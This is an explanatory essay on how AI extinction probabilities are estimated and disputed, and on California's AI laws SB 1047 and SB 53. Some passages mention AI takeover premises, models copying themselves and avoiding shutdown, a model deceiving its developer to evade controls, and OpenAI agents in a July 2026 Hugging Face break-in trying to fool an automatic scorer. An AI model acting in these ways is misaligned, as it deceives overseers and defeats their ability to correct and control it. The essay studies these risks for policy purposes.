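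It is settled that today's AI can't run for long without human labour. Premise 5 is supported in its modest form. Software has already destroyed machinery, and AI can outdo professionals at persuading people to part with money, so a more capable system could probably gain some physical power. The strong form, in which an AI gains enough physical power to overcome humanity, is contested. The laws of physics permit it, but the requirements RAND sets out are demanding, and nobody has shown how an AI would meet all of them against people trying to stop it. An AI that maintains itself without people is untested, because nobody has built a supply chain that can do it.

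## Where the 10 percent estimates of extinction come from

Nobody has shown how an AI would overcome humanity, yet many people who build AI estimate the chance that it will. In September 2026, the most widely circulated figure was 10 percent. Jacob Coxon's resignation post, in which he accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives, drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, backed him and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent.

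Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told BBC Newsnight that 10 percent "seems not an unreasonable estimate", but also that "nobody knows how to estimate it". International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* quotes his earlier remark on CNN that anybody who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess".

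Some people guess the probability of extinction by multiplying the probabilities of the premises in an argument for it. Others poll AI researchers or hold forecasting contests. We have to check that these methods estimate the same thing before comparing their results.

### Different events and different dates

The table shows some of the figures in circulation in September and October 2026. The last two come from Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*

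| Person | Chance | Event | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | over 10% | AI kills all humans | ten years |
| Geoffrey Hinton | about 10% | AI kills all humans | ten years |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 25% | things go "really, really badly" | none given |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI | about 50% | human extinction | none given |
| Marcus Williams, OpenAI (as reported) | 70% | human extinction | three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown |

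Only Hubinger's and Hinton's figures are directly comparable. Irving's coin flip could refer to the next ten years or the next thousand. Williams's 70 percent applies only if governments and companies do nothing, so he could consistently believe that the actual risk is much lower.

Journalists sometimes omit these details. The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026) asks whether to bother with a pension if the chance that everyone will be dead by the next World Cup is more than 10 percent. The question combines Hubinger's percentage with Coxon's date, "the end of the decade". If a 10 percent risk were spread evenly over ten years, the chance of extinction before the summer of 2030 would be a little under 4 percent.

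An estimate depends on the event being forecast as much as on the date. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that even a catastrophe that killed billions would not be extinction. Surveys often ask about extinction together with outcomes that are about as bad, and Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, wonders what those outcomes could be. Permanent rule by machines might qualify. A person who thought that had a 9 percent chance and extinction a 1 percent chance would answer "10 percent" to the combined question, and a headline could then report a 10 percent chance that everyone dies.

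The word "catastrophic" covers an even wider range of outcomes. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10 percent chance of catastrophic outcomes by 2030 under business as usual. The examples of a catastrophe were more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. A million deaths is about one in 8,000 people worldwide, and a single hurricane can cause $100 billion in damage.

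### Carlsmith's six premises

In 2021 Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, published the best-known attempt to calculate the risk. He asked how likely it was that AI systems seeking power against their makers' wishes would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He divided the question into six premises and gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones were true:

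| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| People can build, at an affordable cost, AI that plans, understands its situation and outperforms humans at important tasks | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and use it | 80% |
| Making it safe is much harder than making it merely attractive to use | 40% |
| Some of these systems seek power in ways that do great damage | 65% |
| This grows until humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% |
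| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying them gives:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

Multiplying Carlsmith's six probabilities gives about 5 percent. A reader who disagrees can identify which premise looks wrong and recalculate, which isn't possible with a number from a television interview. But each probability is still Carlsmith's judgement, and multiplying them adds no new evidence.

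The product is also very sensitive to the inputs. Changing only the two 40 percent figures to 60 percent raises it to about 12 percent. If all six premises have the same probability, the product is 0.4 percent when that probability is 40 percent, 10 percent when it is 68, and 53 percent when it is 90. Few people could explain why a premise about the 2050s deserves 68 percent instead of 60, yet using 68 for all six doubles the product. Carlsmith said in 2022 that his estimate had risen to more than 10 percent.

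Yudkowsky objects to the whole procedure, which he says commits the "multiple-stage fallacy." He argues that people hesitate to give any step a probability close to 100 percent, so a long enough list of steps makes almost anything look unlikely. When they estimate the later steps, they also find it hard to imagine that the earlier ones have already happened, and they forget other routes to the same outcome.

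His example is the forecaster Nate Silver's August 2015 estimate that Donald Trump had about a 2 percent chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver listed six stages and gave Trump an even chance of surviving each. Trump won, but that doesn't prove Silver was wrong, because events with a 2 percent chance do happen. The problem is that a candidate who has survived four stages is obviously strong and should have much better than even odds at the fifth.

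Splitting a question into steps that must all occur tends to lower the estimate, while splitting it into alternative routes to the same outcome tends to raise it. In 1994 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler reported that people put the share of deaths from natural causes at 58 percent. When others estimated heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, their answers added up to 73 percent. Someone who lists pathogens, cyberattacks, wars and robots as separate ways for AI to kill us, then adds up the chances, may overestimate the total for the same reason.

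Another dispute is over how to handle very uncertain inputs. Bates, in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, carried that uncertainty through a chain of conditional probabilities and reached a best estimate of about 1.6 percent for a catastrophe caused by out-of-control AGI. Bates argues that averages mislead when possible values range from tiny to large, because a few high values dominate them.

Forum readers of *Dissolving AI Risk* argued about which kind of average to use. Suppose one expert puts the chance of catastrophe at 1 percent and another puts it at 50 percent. The ordinary average is 25.5 percent. The geometric mean, which is the square root of the two numbers multiplied together, is about 7 percent. There are reasons to prefer something like the geometric mean when summarising a group's opinions. But if you think each expert has an even chance of being exactly right, your own estimate should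 be 25.5 percent. Even if we probably live in a fairly safe world, as Bates concludes, the overall risk may still be high because we might live in a dangerous one.

### What AI researchers answer

AI Impacts, the group Katja Grace works with, has run the largest surveys of AI researchers. Its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) questioned people who had recently published at two leading machine-learning conferences. The 2023 survey drew on six such venues and had 2,778 participants, as AI Impacts reports in its summary. Random groups of them got different versions of the question about extinction:

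| What the question asked about, in 2023 | Median answer | Mean answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% | 16% |
| The same outcome, caused by human inability to control AI | 10% | 19% |
| The same outcome as in the first row, within 100 years | 5% | 14% |

The means are about two to three times the medians because a minority gave very high figures. A newspaper can therefore report either 5 percent (the median) or 16 percent (the mean) for the same question. IFLScience's *Many artificial intelligence researchers think there's a chance AI could destroy humanity* mistakenly reports the 5 percent as a mean.

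The second row is odd. Losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction, so extinction by that route can't be more probable than extinction from AI overall, yet its median is twice as high. Perhaps naming a cause makes the outcome easier to imagine. Adding a 100-year limit should have either lowered the answers or left them unchanged, and the median stayed the same.

Wording also changed the forecasts of AI progress. The researchers gave 2047 as the year by which there was an even chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. When the question was about every occupation instead of every task, the year was 2116. An occupation is roughly a set of tasks, so the two dates should be close, and the 69-year gap suggests that the researchers did not have firm views.

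However the question was worded, between 41 and 51 percent of respondents gave extinction or severe disempowerment more than a 10 percent chance. When respondents divided 100 percent among outcomes from extremely good to extremely bad, 38 percent gave at least 10 percent to extremely bad outcomes. In the survey as a whole, 68 percent thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, and nearly half of them still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 percent chance.

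Only about 15 percent of the researchers whom AI Impacts contacted took part, and those worried about AI may have been more likely to answer. In its *FAQ* on the method, AI Impacts replies that misunderstandings have led people to underrate the survey. As a lower bound, if 41 percent of participants put the risk above 10 percent and none of the other researchers would have, then about 6 percent of those invited hold that view. The real share is probably well above that.

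AI Impacts ran its survey again in 2024. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* gives figures from a survey of researchers dated December 2024. The median answer was 10 percent, with a quarter of answers at or below 1 percent and a quarter at 25 percent or higher. Hanania concludes that the field can't agree on anything.

Expertise in AI may also be of limited help with this question. People who train neural networks understand those networks, but extinction would also depend on pathogens, power grids, armies and governments. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* says that most insiders know very little about the fields they expect the catastrophe to come from. Most biologists and generals, in turn, know very little about AI, so no profession has all the relevant knowledge.

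*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 language models from 33 developers answered the AI Impacts question. Their answers centred on 10 percent, probably because the models had learned the published poll results from their training data. People read the same polls, so two researchers who both give 10 percent may not have reached that figure independently.

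### Superforecasters and AI experts

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament that was meant to produce something better than a poll. It brought together specialists and superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events such as elections and wars. For months they exchanged arguments and revised their numbers, and the institute paid them for persuading others as well as for accuracy. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, call it the most elaborate and best-run exercise of its kind. These were the forecasts of extinction from AI by 2100:

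| Group | Lower quarter at or below | Median | Upper quarter at or above |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | close to 0 | 0.38% | 1% |

The median expert thought extinction eight times as likely as the median superforecaster did. The gap remained after months of argument, and the institute reported that few participants had changed their minds.

One way to choose between the groups is to check their earlier forecasts against what happened, as the institute did in 2025. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. The superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7 percent to the results that AI achieved on four benchmarks, and the experts had given 24.6 percent. The superforecasters had put the chance of an AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 2.3 percent, and the experts had put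 it at 8.6 percent. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced gold-level scores in July 2025.

This weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's 2024 recommendation that anyone who gives any weight to the extinction forecasts should prefer the superforecasters'. But it doesn't show that the experts are right about extinction, because someone can correctly predict that AI will get good at mathematics and still be wrong about whether it will kill us. Overall, the two groups were about equally accurate on the tournament's questions, and the people who did best on near-term questions were no more or less worried about extinction than the rest.

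In 2024 the institute published a study of the disagreement. It recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters, and had them read and argue for eight weeks. Neither group moved far towards the other. At the end, the worried group's median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20 percent, and the sceptics' was 0.12 percent.

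The participants also looked for events before 2030 that might change their minds. One of the best they found would be a report, from METR or a similar group, that AI had gained dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. They expected that finding out whether this had happened would narrow the gap between the two groups by about one percentage point out of 20. Their forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The sceptics gave a 30 percent chance, and the worried group 40 percent, that AI would cause extinction, a steep fall in population or widespread misery. Much of the disagreement was therefore about speed, and about how well people would adapt in the meantime.

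In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used AI models to extract the premises behind opinions that guests had expressed on a popular technology podcast, and reached a similar conclusion. Optimists and pessimists about existential risk rarely disagreed about present facts. LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, for example, agreed about the current state of the technology and that extinction would be unacceptable, but disagreed about how quickly AI would become more capable and whether people could recover from failures. If that is typical, more information about today's models will do little to resolve the disagreement unless it also helps predict what comes next.

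### Whether the numbers mean anything

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue that governments should ignore these probabilities. They reposted their essay in 2026 as *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, with a new introduction that calls the latest estimates "no more rigorous than the ones from 2024".

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a probability needs some basis. An insurer can count past accidents among similar drivers, and astronomers can calculate the risk from asteroids because they know how often rocks of each size strike the Earth. Superintelligence has no past cases to count and no theory to calculate from. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal adds that counting the deaths AI has caused so far would probably give a very low figure, but for the wrong technology.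 The estimates therefore rest on judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers".

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people who trust a forecaster because of a good record can't tell from it whether the forecaster exaggerates very small risks. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the exact probability, and another who does the same but never goes below 1 percent, even for a one-in-a-million event. The two forecast separate sets of events, most of which aren't rare. With a common scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to tell with confidence which forecaster is better.

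That number is so large partly because ordinary events obscure the results for rare ones. A test made up only of rare events would be much quicker. If someone correctly gives each of 500 unrelated events a 1 percent chance, about five should happen, and there is less than a 1 percent chance that none will. Researchers could therefore identify people who habitually exaggerate small risks, but they still couldn't tell whether someone who is good at judging rare floods and coups is also good at judging superintelligence.

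The L.A. Times quotes Vermeer, the RAND researcher who calls such forecasts prophecies, as saying that every one of them involves "critical untestable assumptions about how events will unfold". Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, thinks the superforecasters are probably closer to the truth, but says predictions are "all over the place because we are clueless".

Not knowing the probability of extinction is no reason to assume it's low, though. A reader of the 2024 essay asked Narayanan and Kapoor whether the same uncertainty applies to their own claim that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk. They have no more rigorous basis for that claim than Hubinger has for his 10 percent. They do give reasons to think that the published estimates tend to be too high. People who expect AI to transform the world are more likely to work on it, and those who fear it are more likely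 to take up forecasting or join the AI safety community. In a February 2026 survey of 59 leading members of that community, the median estimate for extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100 was 25 percent. Selection could also lower the estimates inside companies, because people who think the risk is intolerable may resign, as Coxon did.

The surveys and tournaments measure people's beliefs reasonably well. Repeated polls have found that a large minority of the AI researchers who answer give at least a 10 percent chance to extinction or something comparable, so that finding is settled. The claim that the whole profession thinks the same way is supported rather than settled, because it requires extrapolating to those who didn't answer. The claim that the chance really is about 10 percent is contested, and whether anybody has any skill at forecasting this event is untested.

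### The number implied by a decision

People who defend the estimates answer that nobody can avoid having one. If you decline to insure a $300,000 house against fire for $600 a year, you are acting as though the yearly chance of losing it is too small to justify the premium, even if you have never put a number on it. Oren Etzioni, the founding head of the Allen Institute for AI, told Broad and Metz in *AI could possibly end humanity* that an escaped virus worries him far more than an escaped AI. He gave no percentage, but that ranking is also a judgement about probabilities. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, argues that stating the figure openly at least lets others hold the forecaster to account.

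Take a rule that costs $10 billion and would cut the chance of extinction by a tenth. Value each of 8.2 billion lives at $1 million, far less than American regulators do. The rule breaks even when:

p × 0.1 × 8.2 billion × $1 million = $10 billion

This gives p ≈ 0.000012, or about one in 80,000. Someone who rejects the rule is either acting as though the chance were lower or doubts that the rule would work. Hubinger and the median superforecaster could both support the rule, although their figures differ by a factor of at least 26.

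Narayanan and Kapoor warn against this kind of calculation. When the possible loss is large enough, almost any invented probability justifies almost any policy, much as Pascal argued that even a small chance of eternal reward was worth betting a life on. The 10 percent figure is also a guess. They argue that a state that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons they could accept, and that an official's hunch is not such a reason, even when stated as a precise number. They don't deny that a government that does nothing is also making a choice. They prefer policies that help across a wide range of possible levels of risk, including a negligible one.

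The disputed estimates matter a great deal for drastic measures. Suppose a 20-year halt to AI would remove the risk entirely, but would also delay medicines that could have saved 82 million people, or 1 percent of humanity. If the chance of extinction is 10 percent, the halt would save, on average, ten times as many people as would die because of the delay. If the chance is 0.38 percent, more than twice as many people would die because of the delay as the halt would save. Nobody can show which figure is right, so the cases for and against such a halt both rest on guesses. A law requiring companies to publish their safety plans and report dangerous incidents needs much less agreement about the odds.

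## How California made AI law before the evidence was settled

In September 2025 California became the first American state to pass a law aimed at preventing catastrophes from the most capable AI models. The law requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. A year earlier, Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a much stricter bill and said any such law had to rest on evidence. Nobody had established by then whether AI could end humanity, so legislators had to decide how much evidence they needed before acting.

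### The bill Newsom vetoed

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced the stricter bill, SB 1047, and both houses passed it at the end of August 2024. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million to train. A chip that performs a thousand trillion operations per second would need about 3,200 years to do that many operations, and 10,000 such chips would need about four months.

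The bill aimed to prevent "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. Before training a covered model, a developer had to write a safety plan and be able to shut the model down promptly. Independent auditors would have checked the developer's compliance every year. The bill's strongest clause banned developers from releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of causing critical harm or helping someone cause it.

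A court applying that clause would have had to judge a risk with no past cases to go by. Negligence law also uses "reasonable" without a number, but jurors can decide whether a driver took reasonable care because they know what careful driving looks like. Engineers still disagree about what careful development of a dangerous model would involve.

In his veto message, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur" before acting, but he insisted that a California law "must be based on empirical evidence and science". He objected that the bill selected models by size and cost, although a small, specialised model might be just as dangerous. He also objected to applying strict standards to the most basic uses of a large model, whether or not it was used in a high-risk setting.

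Senator Scott Wiener's office replied that leading AI experts had helped write the bill, and rejected any suggestion that it lacked an empirical basis. There was evidence in 2024 that models were gaining relevant abilities, but none that a model had caused a catastrophe. Newsom asked for an analysis of where those abilities were heading, but didn't say what result would justify a law like SB 1047.

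### Expected value and Pascal's mugging

Legislators can try to act without settled evidence by comparing expected costs and benefits, as in the earlier break-even calculation for a $10 billion rule. If they value the loss from a catastrophe at $100 trillion, roughly a year of world economic output, a $1 billion rule is worth its cost if it cuts the chance of catastrophe by more than one in 100,000. For someone who puts that chance at 1 percent, the rule would have to remove more than a thousandth of that risk.

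A small probability can be a good reason for a law. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Newsom commissioned after the veto, cites an official estimate that seat belts have saved more than 8,900 American lives a year, or roughly one American in 30,000. We can trust that figure because officials have many years of crash records, but no such records support the figure of one in 100,000 for AI.

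Narayanan and Kapoor's warning also applies to this calculation, because a large enough loss can justify almost any rule. Someone who counts all the people who might ever live could put the loss at $100 quadrillion, and the same rule would then be worth its cost if it cut the risk by one in 100 million. Yudkowsky named this problem Pascal's mugging in 2007. In Bostrom's version, an unarmed mugger asks for your wallet and promises to come back tomorrow with a fortune. You are almost certain that he is lying, but he can keep raising his offer until handing over the wallet has a higher expected value than keeping it.

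An opponent of the rule can use the same trick by claiming that the rule would delay an AI able to stop a deadly pandemic, and so raise the risk of extinction by one in 50 million. Nobody can measure either effect, so the result depends on who invents the larger number.

People who fear AI reply that they put the risk at 1 or 10 percent, not one in 100 million, and that insuring against a 10 percent risk is ordinary prudence. This is a good answer to the charge that they are worrying about almost nothing, but a legislator also needs to know how much a particular rule would reduce the risk. Someone could have good reasons for the 10 percent estimate without having any reason to think that yearly audits would remove even a thousandth of that risk.

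### The costs of precaution

The precautionary principle assigns the burden of proof, so nobody has to invent probabilities. Under the mild form that governments adopted at Rio de Janeiro in 1992, a lack of full scientific certainty does not justify postponing cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. Newsom's remark about not waiting for a catastrophe is close to this form. The strict form forbids an activity until somebody proves it safe.

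Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, wants researchers to treat every claim that an AI system is safe as false until it survives severe tests. He compares AI with aviation, where designers aim for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. A billion hours is about 114,000 years, too long for a test flight, so they calculate the failure rate from those of parts they can test. Navaie does not propose the same target for AI, which has no comparable failure data, and he accepts that no finite set of tests could fully establish the safety of a general-purpose system. A law requiring full proof of safety before release would therefore ban such systems permanently.

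Bans can do harm too. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany began closing its nuclear reactors early and burned more coal and gas instead. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha estimated in 2019 that the extra air pollution was killing about 1,100 people a year. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that the strict principle, if applied consistently, forbids every option, because doing nothing is also risky.

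The German example differs from AI in one important way, because a country can build new power stations but nobody can undo extinction. That is a good reason to give up more to avoid extinction than to avoid a loss we could recover from. But probability still matters, because anyone can make up an irreversible disaster.

### Evidence before anything has gone wrong

Newsom chose three academics to lead the working group that wrote the report: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the state's supreme court. Li had publicly opposed SB 1047. When Newsom vetoed it, Courthouse News quoted her as saying that governing AI well would "depend upon scientific evidence".

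The group's final report, from June 2025, takes no position on any bill. Bommasani and colleagues count as evidence both harm that has already happened and the results of theory, simulation, historical comparison and adversarial testing, in which experts try to make a system misbehave. They point out that we can predict the harm from a nuclear weapon without watching one explode. But that prediction relies on well-tested physics, and we have no comparably tested theory of superintelligence.

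The *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* follows the first *International AI Safety Report* in separating risks with established evidence of harm from those where the evidence is unclear but growing. The first group includes scams, fake intimate images, biased systems and loss of privacy, and the second includes AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. The final version, published in June 2025, says that evidence on weapons and loss of control had grown since the March draft.

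The report's main historical warning is tobacco. In 1954 an American Cancer Society study found that smokers had a 52 percent higher death rate, but American cigarette packets carried no federal warning until 1966, and that warning was a single mild sentence. The tobacco companies publicly emphasised doubt even though their own research had confirmed the danger. The report's example of a missed opportunity is the early internet, which its designers built for a small, trusted community. In 1988 a student's program spread to 5 to 10 percent of all connected computers within a day. By then the network's security weaknesses were part of its design and very hard to remove.

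The warnings were right in all these cases, but they were wrong about saccharin. In 1977 American regulators proposed banning the sweetener because it gave rats bladder cancer. Congress blocked the ban, required a warning label and ordered more research. Scientists later found that the cancers came from a process that doesn't occur in people, and Congress dropped the label in 2000. The label was unnecessary, but it was cheap and easy to remove, and people who needed a sugar substitute could still buy one.

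The comparison with tobacco has another limit. Cigarette companies were hiding what they knew, and a disclosure law might have exposed it. AI companies know things about their models that outsiders don't, but nobody knows what goals a superintelligence would have, so a disclosure law can't force companies to reveal them.

### What SB 53 kept and dropped

Wiener wrote a new bill, SB 53, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025. AGORA, an online collection of AI laws, has the full text as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The table compares SB 53 with the bill Newsom vetoed.

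| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (signed) |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train | Over 10²⁶ operations; most duties only for companies with revenue above $500 million |
| Catastrophe | Mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage | Over 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage |
| Safety plan | Must meet a duty of reasonable care | Company writes, publishes and follows its own |
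| Release of a dangerous model | Banned if the risk is unreasonable | No ban |
| Ability to shut down | Required | Not required |
| Independent audits | Every year | None required |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Largest fine | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, 30% for repeat violations | $1 million per violation |
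| Whistleblowers | Protects all employees | Protects employees who work on these risks |

SB 53 keeps the computing threshold, even though Newsom had objected to selecting models by size. Its revenue threshold focuses the law even more on big companies. The main change was to those companies' duties, which legislators made light enough to justify on weaker evidence, though the evidence of danger had also grown since the veto.

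Under SB 53, each company decides which abilities would count as dangerous and what it will do about them. It can weaken its plan later if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Bengio and colleagues report that 12 companies published or updated such plans in 2025, most of them voluntarily. The law mainly makes these promises enforceable, and a later statement from Senator Scott Wiener's office describes it that way. However, the largest fine is less than 0.2 percent of a covered company's yearly revenue. Business groups still opposed the bill, according to KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*.

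The Office of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) quotes the working group's leaders as saying that the law moves towards their principle of "trust but verify". However, the law does much more for trust than for verification. Bommasani and colleagues concluded from the tobacco case that transparency is not enough without independent checks, but SB 53 only makes large companies disclose how far they involved outside evaluators. Companies can also redact trade secrets if they explain why, and METR's heavily redacted report on Anthropic shows how much information redaction can keep from outsiders.

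California's law on frontier AI models took effect in January 2026. Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that a New York law on the same kind of model takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 shows how narrow California's definition of a reportable incident is. Most of its categories require deaths, injuries or damage on a catastrophic scale, and nobody was hurt. The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. OpenAI's agents mostly tried to fool an automatic scorer, so lawyers could argue either way about whether this category applies. SB 1047 would probably have covered the break-in more easily, because its definition included AI acting on its own in ways no user had requested, when this demonstrably increased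 the risk of critical harm.

The public can't see how companies have interpreted the new definition, because SB 53 exempts their incident reports from the state's public records law. The state must publish anonymized summaries every year from January 2027. Until then, outsiders can't easily judge whether the reporting works. No one has tested whether it lowers the risk of catastrophe.

### The argument over waiting for more evidence

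Bengio and colleagues call the legislators' problem the "evidence dilemma". AI improves quickly and evidence about its risks arrives slowly, so governments that act early may choose the wrong measures, while those that wait may leave people unprotected. The 2025 edition of their report warned that early measures might be ineffective or unnecessary, and the 2026 edition adds that they can become entrenched. Entrenchment is a fair worry about SB 53, which requires a yearly review of its definitions but has no expiry date.

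Rishi Bommasani, Fei-Fei Li and other academics argued in the journal *Science* in July 2025 that governments should base AI policy on evidence and use policy to produce it. They proposed more disclosure by companies, legal protection for outside researchers who test models, and monitoring of harm after models are released. On this view, a law like SB 53 is partly a way to gather evidence, and legislators don't need to wait until the evidence is settled to pass it.

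Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell (2025) are more suspicious of the demand for evidence. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, they argue that a high standard of proof favours delay, as it did for tobacco and oil companies. They also argue that the available evidence is biased, because companies decide what to disclose and researchers study harms that are easy to measure and have happened before.

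Their point about unprecedented harms follows from simple probability. If a disaster has a 5 percent chance of happening each year, you would have to watch for about 58 years to have a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once. A government that waits for an observed case will usually act too late, and if the disaster is extinction, it will never act.

The two groups want many of the same laws, including more disclosure, and differ mainly in what they fear. Bommasani and his co-authors worry that governments will regulate without knowing enough, while Casper and his co-authors worry that companies will use the lack of knowledge as an excuse to avoid regulation. Casper's group is right that a lack of evidence shouldn't block laws meant to collect it. Their argument is weaker for expensive restrictions, because if a lack of evidence never counted against a restriction, any imagined harm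 could justify one.

### Preparing for damage instead of restricting AI

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor reject the assumption that AI is about to become a superintelligence beyond human control. They expect it to change society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations are slow to adopt even useful inventions. They would rather build resilience, meaning society's ability to absorb damage and recover, than impose restrictions based on speculation about superintelligence.

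Narayanan and Kapoor give phishing as an example. A request for a persuasive email often doesn't reveal whether it comes from a salesman or a thief, so training a model to refuse would also block honest users. Email filters and web browsers can check the sender and the link, and they work whether a person or an AI wrote the message. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that limiting who may build powerful AI would concentrate it in a few companies, so a single failure could affect everyone. If AI turns out to be a normal technology, they think such limits would make society less safe.

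Resilience works only if people survive the first disaster and can learn from it. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that AI gets power over the world only when people give it that power, so people can withhold it. This is again the dispute over premise 5. Anyone unsure about that premise has reason to want both better defences and some limits on the most dangerous systems.

Some measures are worthwhile even to people who disagree widely about the risk. Assume again that a catastrophe would cost $100 trillion. A disclosure law that cost $100 million and removed 1 percent of the risk would be worth its cost if the chance of catastrophe were above one in 10,000. A long halt to AI development that cost $10 trillion and removed half the risk would be worth its cost only if that chance were above 20 percent.

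The 1 percent figure for the disclosure law is still invented. But incident reports also help with ordinary hacking, and better pandemic surveillance saves lives even if no AI ever designs a virus. These benefits make such measures easier to justify than a halt, which has to be justified almost entirely by the catastrophe it might prevent. *AI as Normal Technology* recommends incident reporting and whistleblower protections, both of which are in SB 53.

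### Insurance prices for imagined disasters

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more disciplined way to quantify the risk of disasters that have never happened. One team would write detailed scenarios of AI catastrophes. Insurance underwriters, working separately, would then estimate the likelihood and cost of each. The two groups would repeat the process, and officials would use the combined results.

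American terrorism insurance is a precedent. In 2024, a federal programme asked insurers to estimate their losses from a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over Atlanta. The scenario specified the street corner, the amount of explosive and the wind direction.

The basic calculation multiplies two estimates:

expected yearly loss = expected events per year × average loss per event

If underwriters expected an AI-assisted attack on a power grid once in 200 years, with an average loss of $50 billion, the expected loss would be $250 million a year. Carpenter and colleagues think the method could reduce excessive fear as well as complacency, since a frightening story would have to satisfy people who demand to know how each step would happen.

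The question about Atlanta is only about what the bomb would cost, though, which insurers can estimate from property values and wages. Their probabilities for an AI catastrophe could be as much guesswork as the ones in surveys. A detailed story can also seem more likely than a vague one, although every added detail makes it less likely. Keeping the writers and underwriters apart may reduce that effect but probably won't remove it.

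The method is more promising for large but survivable disasters than for extinction. An insurer that underestimates the cost of a blackout loses money and has a reason to do better next time. Nobody would be left to claim on a policy against extinction, so insurers would have no financial reason to price it correctly.

### Whether talk of extinction crowds out present harms

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested whether warnings about extinction distract people from harm that AI is already doing, as many critics complain. For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), they ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, and others read about present harms or benefits. The catastrophe headlines made people more worried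 about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation. Every group was more concerned about present harms than about catastrophe.

The experiments are good evidence against the claim that public concern is a fixed quantity. They don't show how legislators divide their time, which is much more limited. California offers a little evidence on that. In the 30 days before he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom signed more than a dozen bills on specific, known risks from AI. In August 2026, his office announced that he had signed another, on AI and the State Bar, which licenses lawyers.

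The working group left jobs and the environmental effects of data centres out of its report, and SB 53 does nothing about scams or fake intimate images, even though its own experts found the evidence of harm from both established. Other California laws deal with some of these harms, so leaving them out doesn't prove that the state neglected them. To find out whether extinction warnings displace other work, researchers would have to compare the money, staff and hearings that governments gave to present harms before and after the warnings became common.
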